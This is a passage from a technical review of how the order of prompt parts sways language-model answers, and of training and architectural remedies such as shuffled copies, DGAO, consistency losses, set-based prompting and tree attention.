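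GPT-5.4's sensitivity to order varied widely between tasks. At high reasoning effort, it almost always gave the same answer when problems about people standing in line were reordered, except on the longest lines, yet it changed its answer on two-thirds of the story pairs. These tests vary different kinds of order, but their results make it hard to describe a model as simply sensitive or insensitive to order.

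The order of responses can sway a weak judge even when there is a correct answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested existing judges on pairs of responses to prompts with explicit instructions. RRM-7B, which reasons before it chooses, scored 75.8% with one arrangement of the responses and 29.6% with another. The average is 52.7%, close to chance, so the judge seems to have relied mostly on position.

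### Reward, scale, data or reasoning?

The size of an order effect depends on what changes places, whether there is a correct answer and whether the model reasons first.

| What changes places | Models and task | Correct answer? | Reasoning first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and premise | Nine pairs of small models, reading tests | Yes | No | Gap of 14.7 points before tuning, 14.1 after |
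| Question and premise | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reading tests | Yes | Off, then on | Gap of 11.8 points without reasoning, 2.0 with it |
| Verdict options | OLMo-3 7B Instruct, moral accounts | No | No | Standard deviation of 0.31 before DPO, 0.50 after |
| Verdict options | Eleven commercial models, moral accounts | No | Briefly | 2.1-point preference for the first option |
| Categories | Gemma 4 31B, classification | Yes | Not specified | 0–2.4% of answers changed |
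| Two stories | GPT-5.4, near-identical versions | No | Yes | 66% of clear choices flipped |

Only the results for OLMo-3 7B Instruct and the *Writing-Zero* judge compare order effects in one model before and after a stage of reward tuning, and the effects changed in opposite directions. The difference may depend on whether order-dependent answers lowered the reward during training. The judge was trained to choose between two responses, so favouring one position could make it choose wrongly. Ranking ordinary chat responses doesn't directly penalise a model for changing its moral verdict when "wrong" and "acceptable" are swapped. This explanation is plausible, but these results don't test it because the two models also differ in their data and tuning method.

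Scale seems to help in some cases. With plain prompts, the standard deviation on moral accounts was 0.56 in OLMo-3 7B Instruct and 0.09 in the 32B version. But the two models' training also differed, and GPT-5.4, a strong model, still had a large order effect on the stories. The 7B Instruct and Think models are the same size and share a base model, so the gap between them must come from their later training, where the most obvious difference is the data.

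Reasoning has the clearest effect, because researchers can switch it on and off without changing the model's parameters. Gemini's gap therefore narrowed because of reasoning, not additional reward tuning. But reward tuning may have made that reasoning effective, and so contributed indirectly to the narrowing. To measure that contribution, researchers could give two copies of a base model the same imitation tuning, tune only one of them further by reward, and let both reason before answering in each order.

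## Can training be designed to remove order sensitivity?

Ordinary reward tuning never compares a model's answers across orders, so developers who want consistent answers have to change the data, the reward or the model's design. The simplest option is to change the data by copying each training example several times and shuffling the contents of each copy, then train the model to give the same correct answer for every copy.

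Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, tested this on three models with three or four billion parameters. The tasks were solving mathematics problems, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and answering questions from documents. Each prompt contained either several solved examples or five documents, only one of them relevant, followed by a new question. Chu and colleagues shuffled the examples or documents but never moved the question, so their results concern the order of premises, not the order of question and premise. They trained one version of each model by imitation on 2,000 prompts in their original order, and another on eight shuffled versions of each prompt, 16,000 in all.

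The shuffled copies raised the consistency rate in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test, but lowered accuracy in 14. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Test | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, shuffled copies (%) | Consistency, original order (%) | Consistency, shuffled copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 89.47 | 87.62 | 99.08 | 99.08 |
| Documents (SQuAD) | 73.73 | 58.11 | 88.98 | 82.62 |
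| Documents (SearchQA) | 58.72 | 56.34 | 81.21 | 86.45 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.85 | 14.36 | 56.78 | 58.00 |
| Mathematics (CM17K) | 15.08 | 10.00 | 70.45 | 77.12 |

Accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model trained on shuffled copies gave a wrong answer to all eight versions of a problem about the number of rodents in a pet shop. Chu and colleagues also measured how often the reordered versions of a question received the model's most common wrong answer. On GSM8K, this rate rose from 37.56% to 46.87%.

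They suggest that the models traded accuracy for consistency, but overfitting, which they also mention, seems a better explanation. The training data contained only correct answers, so nothing in it encouraged repeating a mistake. On SQuAD, Llama's consistency fell along with its accuracy, which doesn't look like a trade. Both versions made three passes through their training data, so one trained on each question three times and the other 24 times.

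Shuffled copies worked much better in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), which trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sets of logic problems, adding one copy of each problem with its premises shuffled. This raised each model's average accuracy by 7 to 14 points compared with training on the originals alone. On one set, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 70.65% to 81.70% with the premises in their original order and from 68.65% to 80.15% with them shuffled. The shuffled copies also helped when models were compared after the same number of training steps, so the extra training can't explain the whole improvement.

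But the models mostly became more accurate without becoming less sensitive to order. Shuffling the problems lowered Llama 3's average score by 1.1 points when it was trained without the extra copies and by 1.7 points when it was trained with them. Llama 2's gap did shrink, from 2.0 points to 0.5. Some of the differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. When He and colleagues varied how far the copies departed from the original order, Mistral's accuracy jumped from 51% to 69% between two neighbouring settings, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of order.

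The number of shuffled copies seems to matter. In a further test by He and colleagues, accuracy on problems in their original order was 77.30% with one shuffled copy, 83.45% with three and 77.65% with five. Four passes through the original and five shuffled copies gave the model 24 exposures to each problem, the same number as in the experiment by Chu and colleagues. He and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of general chat data, which may have limited overfitting.

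Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, separated the effect of new orders from that of repetition. A decision model takes a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability in a single pass, without writing a response. They trained one with 1.7 billion parameters on about 890,000 examples and measured its accuracy drop, which is its average accuracy over many orders of the options minus the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested.

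After one pass through the data, the drop was 10.4 points. After four passes, it was 14.2 points when the order stayed the same and 9.5 when each pass used a new order. New orders therefore reduced the drop by 4.7 points over four passes, but most of that reduction only offset the increase caused by repeating the data.

Training can also vary the order of steps in the response. Premises can usually go in any order, but a step that uses an earlier result has to follow it. He and colleagues shuffled the steps of worked solutions within this constraint, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points. Ignoring the constraint lowered Llama 3's accuracy on one set of shuffled problems from 76.85% to 69.21%.

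### Rewarding correct answers in several orders

Reward tuning can also use reordered prompts. Chu and colleagues compared their own method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), with two ordinary ones, PPO and GRPO, but only on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training | SQuAD accuracy (%) | SQuAD consistency (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original order | 73.73 | 88.98 | 22.85 | 56.78 |
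| PPO | 73.02 | 86.90 | 22.99 | 56.21 |
| GRPO | 73.11 | 88.15 | 22.92 | 55.70 |
| DGAO | 75.44 | 89.60 | 23.19 | 58.47 |

On SQuAD, PPO lowered the consistency rate by 2.08 points and GRPO by 0.83, while DGAO raised it by 0.62. Chu and colleagues conclude that traditional reinforcement learning can't make a model less sensitive to order. These results are weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the differences are about two points or less, have no margins of error, and come from one small model.

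The methods may not have used the same data either. The imitation baseline used 2,000 prompts in their original order. DGAO started with imitation on 8,000 shuffled prompts, then used another 8,000 for reward tuning. Chu and colleagues don't say which prompts they used for PPO and GRPO. If those methods trained only on the original order, DGAO had an advantage unrelated to how it calculates rewards.

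DGAO improved on the imitation baseline fairly reliably. Across three models and five tests, accuracy rose in all 15 cases and consistency in 14, but most of the gains in consistency were below two points and the largest was 3.51. Telling Llama to ignore the order of the text changed its consistency by at most 0.23 points. Moving the relevant document to the front raised consistency by 3.37 points on SQuAD and 6.78 on SearchQA, more than DGAO did, but this requires already knowing which document is relevant.

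### What DGAO rewards

For each question, DGAO takes eight shuffled versions of the prompt and generates one response to each. These eight responses form a group, and several groups form a batch. A correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The advantage of a response is:

*A* = α (group mean − batch mean) + (1 − α) (reward − group mean)

Chu and colleagues describe the first part as rewarding stability across orders and the second as rewarding accuracy. The setting α controls the balance between them, and they use 0.5 in their main experiments. With that value, the formula becomes:

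*A* = ½ (group mean − batch mean) + ½ (reward − group mean) = ½ (reward − batch mean)

The group mean cancels out, and the ½ has no effect because DGAO divides every advantage by the batch's standard deviation. At this setting, the method rewards each response for being more accurate than the batch average. It treats the eight versions of a question like eight unrelated prompts, with no separate reward for consistency.

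Other values of α do keep the group mean. Suppose the model answers six of the eight versions correctly, for a group mean of 0.75, and the batch mean is 0.5. Before the final scaling, the advantages are:

| α | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

When α is above 0.75, training reinforces the two wrong answers in this group because the other six were right. This helps explain why the model did badly at α = 1, where its SearchQA accuracy was 57.82%, below the imitation baseline.

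The group mean is also a poor measure of stability, because it is zero whether the model makes the same mistake eight times or makes eight different mistakes. Including it doesn't make the average update favour consistency either. The model generates the eight responses independently, so the rewards for the other seven act like a random baseline for each response. They make the update noisier without changing its average direction, apart from the effects of scaling and of the limits on each update. For any α, the average update pushes towards the correct answer in each order separately.

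In practice, changing α affected consistency. On SearchQA, the consistency rate rose from 80.30% at α = 0 to 84.72% at 0.5 and 87.50% at 0.8, then fell to 80.39% at 1. Accuracy was highest at 0.5, at 62.51%, and fell to 59.80% at 0.8. Reinforcing a whole group, including its mistakes, may lead the model to settle on whichever answer it already gives most often. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why consistency fell at α = 1.

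The results at α = 0 also suggest why DGAO beat GRPO. At this setting, DGAO compares each response only with its own group, much as GRPO does, except that the group contains responses to eight orders. Accuracy on SQuAD was 75.41%, almost the same as the 75.44% at α = 0.5 and well above GRPO's 73.11%. Consistency was 89.16%, about two-thirds of the way from GRPO's figure to DGAO's at α = 0.5. Most of DGAO's advantage on this test therefore seems to come from training on shuffled prompts, including the imitation stage, rather than from the term that Chu and colleagues added to reward stability.

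That makes the experiment more encouraging for ordinary reward tuning than the paper suggests. Rewarding correct answers to prompts in many orders may be enough to improve accuracy and consistency a little. Researchers could test this by training the same starting model with PPO, GRPO and DGAO on the same shuffled prompts.

### Rewarding agreement between orders

A reward that favours consistency has to depend on several answers together. For example, a model could receive a reward of 1 only when it is right in both orders. Of the two models described earlier with the same average reward, the one with accuracies of 95% and 65% in the two orders would then average 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.6175, and the one with 80% in both would average 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. This reward also favours improving the first model's weaker order, because an extra point of accuracy with the question first adds 0.0095 to its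 average reward, compared with 0.0065 for an extra point with the premise first.

Training can also reward agreement across orders. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a version of GRPO whose groups contain responses to several orders of the same prompt. The method converts each answer letter into the option it stands for, because "A" in one order and "C" in another can be the same choice. On multiple-choice questions, a response earns an extra reward for matching the majority of its group. When the model judges other responses, the extra reward depends on how many pairs of its verdicts agree.

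An agreement reward can reinforce a mistake if most answers share it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and matching the majority earns 0.3. If six answers in a group of eight share the same error, they earn 0.3 each and the two correct ones earn 1 each, so training still favours the correct answer. If the agreement reward were above 1, training would favour the error.

On questions of opinion, where opposite answers can earn the same score, an agreement reward rewards the model for taking the same side in both orders. But the model may become less likely to argue the other side at all, and the side it settles on could depend on small differences in its initial answers.

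### Comparing the probabilities directly

Developers can also train a model to be consistent without rewarding its responses. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any training that encourages similar outputs, or similar internal representations, for related inputs without needing the correct answers. In its simplest form, training reduces this quantity:

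Loss = average of *d*(output for version 1, output for version 2)

Here *d* measures the difference between two outputs. The two versions could be paraphrases, or the premise-first and question-first orders of one prompt. In the second case, the loss directly compares the outputs for the two orders.

Researchers have mostly applied the idea to wording. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, lists paraphrases, prompt length and irrelevant facts about the user among the things that shouldn't change an answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares its own methods with a consistency loss called PPCL. PPCL puts every version of an example in the same batch and averages the difference between the model's probabilities over all pairs of versions. Training adds this average to the ordinary loss, so the model still learns from the correct responses.

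The ordinary loss is important because agreement alone is easy to achieve. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model only to give the same answers to paraphrased questions about medical images. The model learned to give one answer, such as "yes", to every question. The researchers then used a combined loss:

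Loss = ½ [KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)] + λ × accuracy loss

Here *p* and *q* are the answer probabilities for the original question and its paraphrase, KL measures the difference between them, and λ sets the weight of the accuracy part. If the library model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the premise first and 0.6 with the question first, the consistency part is about 0.27. It falls to zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.9, 0.6 or 0.01, so only the accuracy part distinguishes these outcomes.

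Contrasting examples can also prevent this collapse. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that brings a model's representations of paraphrased instructions closer together and pushes apart its representations of prompts that share an instruction but differ in content. For the library question, a contrasting prompt would change the opening hours in the premise. The model would have to ignore the premise's position but still respond to its content.

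A symmetric loss can also pull the model's answers in the better order towards its answers in the worse one. If a developer knows that a model does better with the premise first, it makes more sense to hold the premise-first answer fixed and move only the question-first answer. Gupta and Gandelsman did this with images, one test item at a time, and almost closed the gap. A consistency loss used in training would do the same over many examples, and what the model learns might carry over to new questions.

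### Removing the order from the model's input

Training can make a model less sensitive to order, but it can't guarantee that reordering will never change an answer. Changing how the model processes the prompt can provide that guarantee. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced set-based prompting, which hides the order of chosen parts of the prompt, such as the options of a multiple-choice question.

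A model has two sources of information about order: causal attention and a position number for each token. Set-based prompting changes both:

1. Every option starts at the same position number. If the text before the options ends at position 20, the first word of each option gets position 21.
2. The tokens of an option can draw on the text before the options and on earlier tokens of the same option, but not on other options.
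3. The text after the options continues from the end of the longest one, and its tokens can draw on all of them.

Swapping two options no longer changes their position numbers or the tokens they can draw on, so their representations stay the same. Later tokens combine these representations in a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The model therefore assigns the same probabilities to everything it generates afterwards, including any reasoning, whatever the order of the options. This guarantee doesn't hold if the options are labelled with letters or numbers, because these reveal an order, so McIlroy-Young and colleagues put the options in quotation marks instead.

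They tested the method on models that had never been trained with it. On a set of common-sense questions, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct had accuracy within the range produced by two ordinary orders of the options. On a general-knowledge test, they compared the method with all 24 orders of four options. It did about as well as a typical order in the Llama 2 models, but only as well as the worst order in Llama 3. Some of this loss probably occurs because the models are unfamiliar with prompts arranged this way. Brown and McIlroy-Young (2025), in *Order Independence with Finetuning*, found that training models on such prompts significantly improved their accuracy.

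Liu and colleagues tested a closely related design, tree attention, in which the options branch off from a shared context. They first measured order effects in ten existing decision models. On a difficult knowledge test with ten options, accuracy fell by 13.5% to 64.2% relative to average accuracy when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested. For OpenAI's Decisions API, this drop grew from 2.2% with four options to 55.8% with 151 on a different test.

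This measure becomes stricter as the number of options grows, because Liu and colleagues tested one order per option. With 151 options, a model that fails in just one of the 151 orders is counted as failing. Two of those orders gave different answers only 13.5% of the time, so a typical user would notice much less inconsistency than the 55.8% suggests. The stricter measure matters more when a system makes many decisions in a row. On a web navigation test, the most robust model kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step but only 53.8% by the fifth.

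Liu and colleagues then compared eight remedies on their own 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows averages over seven tests for seven of them.

| Remedy | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 10.4 |
| Correct for a general preference for some positions | 67.9 | 12.5 |
| Adjust the model's confidence at each position | 68.0 | 10.4 |
| Train on new orders, two passes | 68.6 | 9.8 |
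| Average the answers over eight random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 |
| Shortlist the options, then average over several orders | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Process each option without the question | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, added without retraining | 66.8 | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9 | 0.0 |

The remaining remedy, averaging over rotations of the option list, was too slow to run on every test. On the three tests unlike the training data, it reduced the drop from 12.4 points to 5.0.

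The two corrections for position failed, which suggests that the effect of a position on this model's answers depends on the question. Shortlisting removed the order effect but used 14 to 32 times as many tokens. Tree attention removed it in a single pass and, with training, did not lower average accuracy.

A model without an order effect can still be worse overall than one with it. Liu and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model with tree attention, which averaged 74.3% in every order. The slightly larger d3-mini, from another developer, averaged 78.9% and was right in every order tested 72.7% of the time. For many users, d3-mini would be the better choice even though its answers sometimes change with the order.

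### Why a question and its premise are different

Tree attention works well for options because they are interchangeable. A model needs the question and the opening hours to judge whether "yes" is correct, but it usually doesn't need the other options until it makes the final choice. An option like "both of the above" is an exception.

A question and its premise depend on each other. If a model processed them as parallel branches, neither could draw on the other:

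Premise-first: h(P) = *f*(P), h(Q) = *f*(P, Q)

Question-first: h(Q) = *f*(Q), h(P) = *f*(Q, P)

Parallel: h(P) = *f*(P), h(Q) = *f*(Q)

The parallel arrangement would guarantee the same answer in both orders, but the model could match the question to the premise only afterwards, at the end of the prompt or in its response. The arrangement would remove the order effect partly by eliminating the advantage of putting the premise first.

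Two results suggest that processing the question and premise in parallel could lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues processed each option without the question, average accuracy fell by 7.4 points. On questions that asked which option was not correct, it fell from 68.0% to 44.4%, presumably because the model needs access to the "not" when it processes an option. Ok and Lee's Llama and Gemma models also lost accuracy when the options couldn't attend to the passage. Neither experiment processed a whole question in parallel with its premise, and training might recover some of the loss. A model that reasons before it answers would also have more chances to match the question with the premise.

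Averaging over orders works better for a question and its premise than for a long list of options. A list of 151 options has more than 10²⁶⁰ possible orders, so a model can't average over all of them. Since a question and its premise have only two orders, running the model on both and averaging the probabilities gives the same answer whichever order the user chose. But the average includes the weaker order. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95 with the premise first and 0.70 with the question first, the average is 0.825.

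If one order is reliably better, software can rearrange every prompt into that order before the model receives it. The user then gets 0.95 either way, and the model runs only once. This is easy when a search system supplies the documents and the user supplies the question, because the software already knows which is which. It is harder when someone writes both in one message, perhaps with a second question in the middle. Repeating the prompt avoids the need to separate them, but the repeated text still has an order, so repetition can reduce the effect but isn't guaranteed to remove it.
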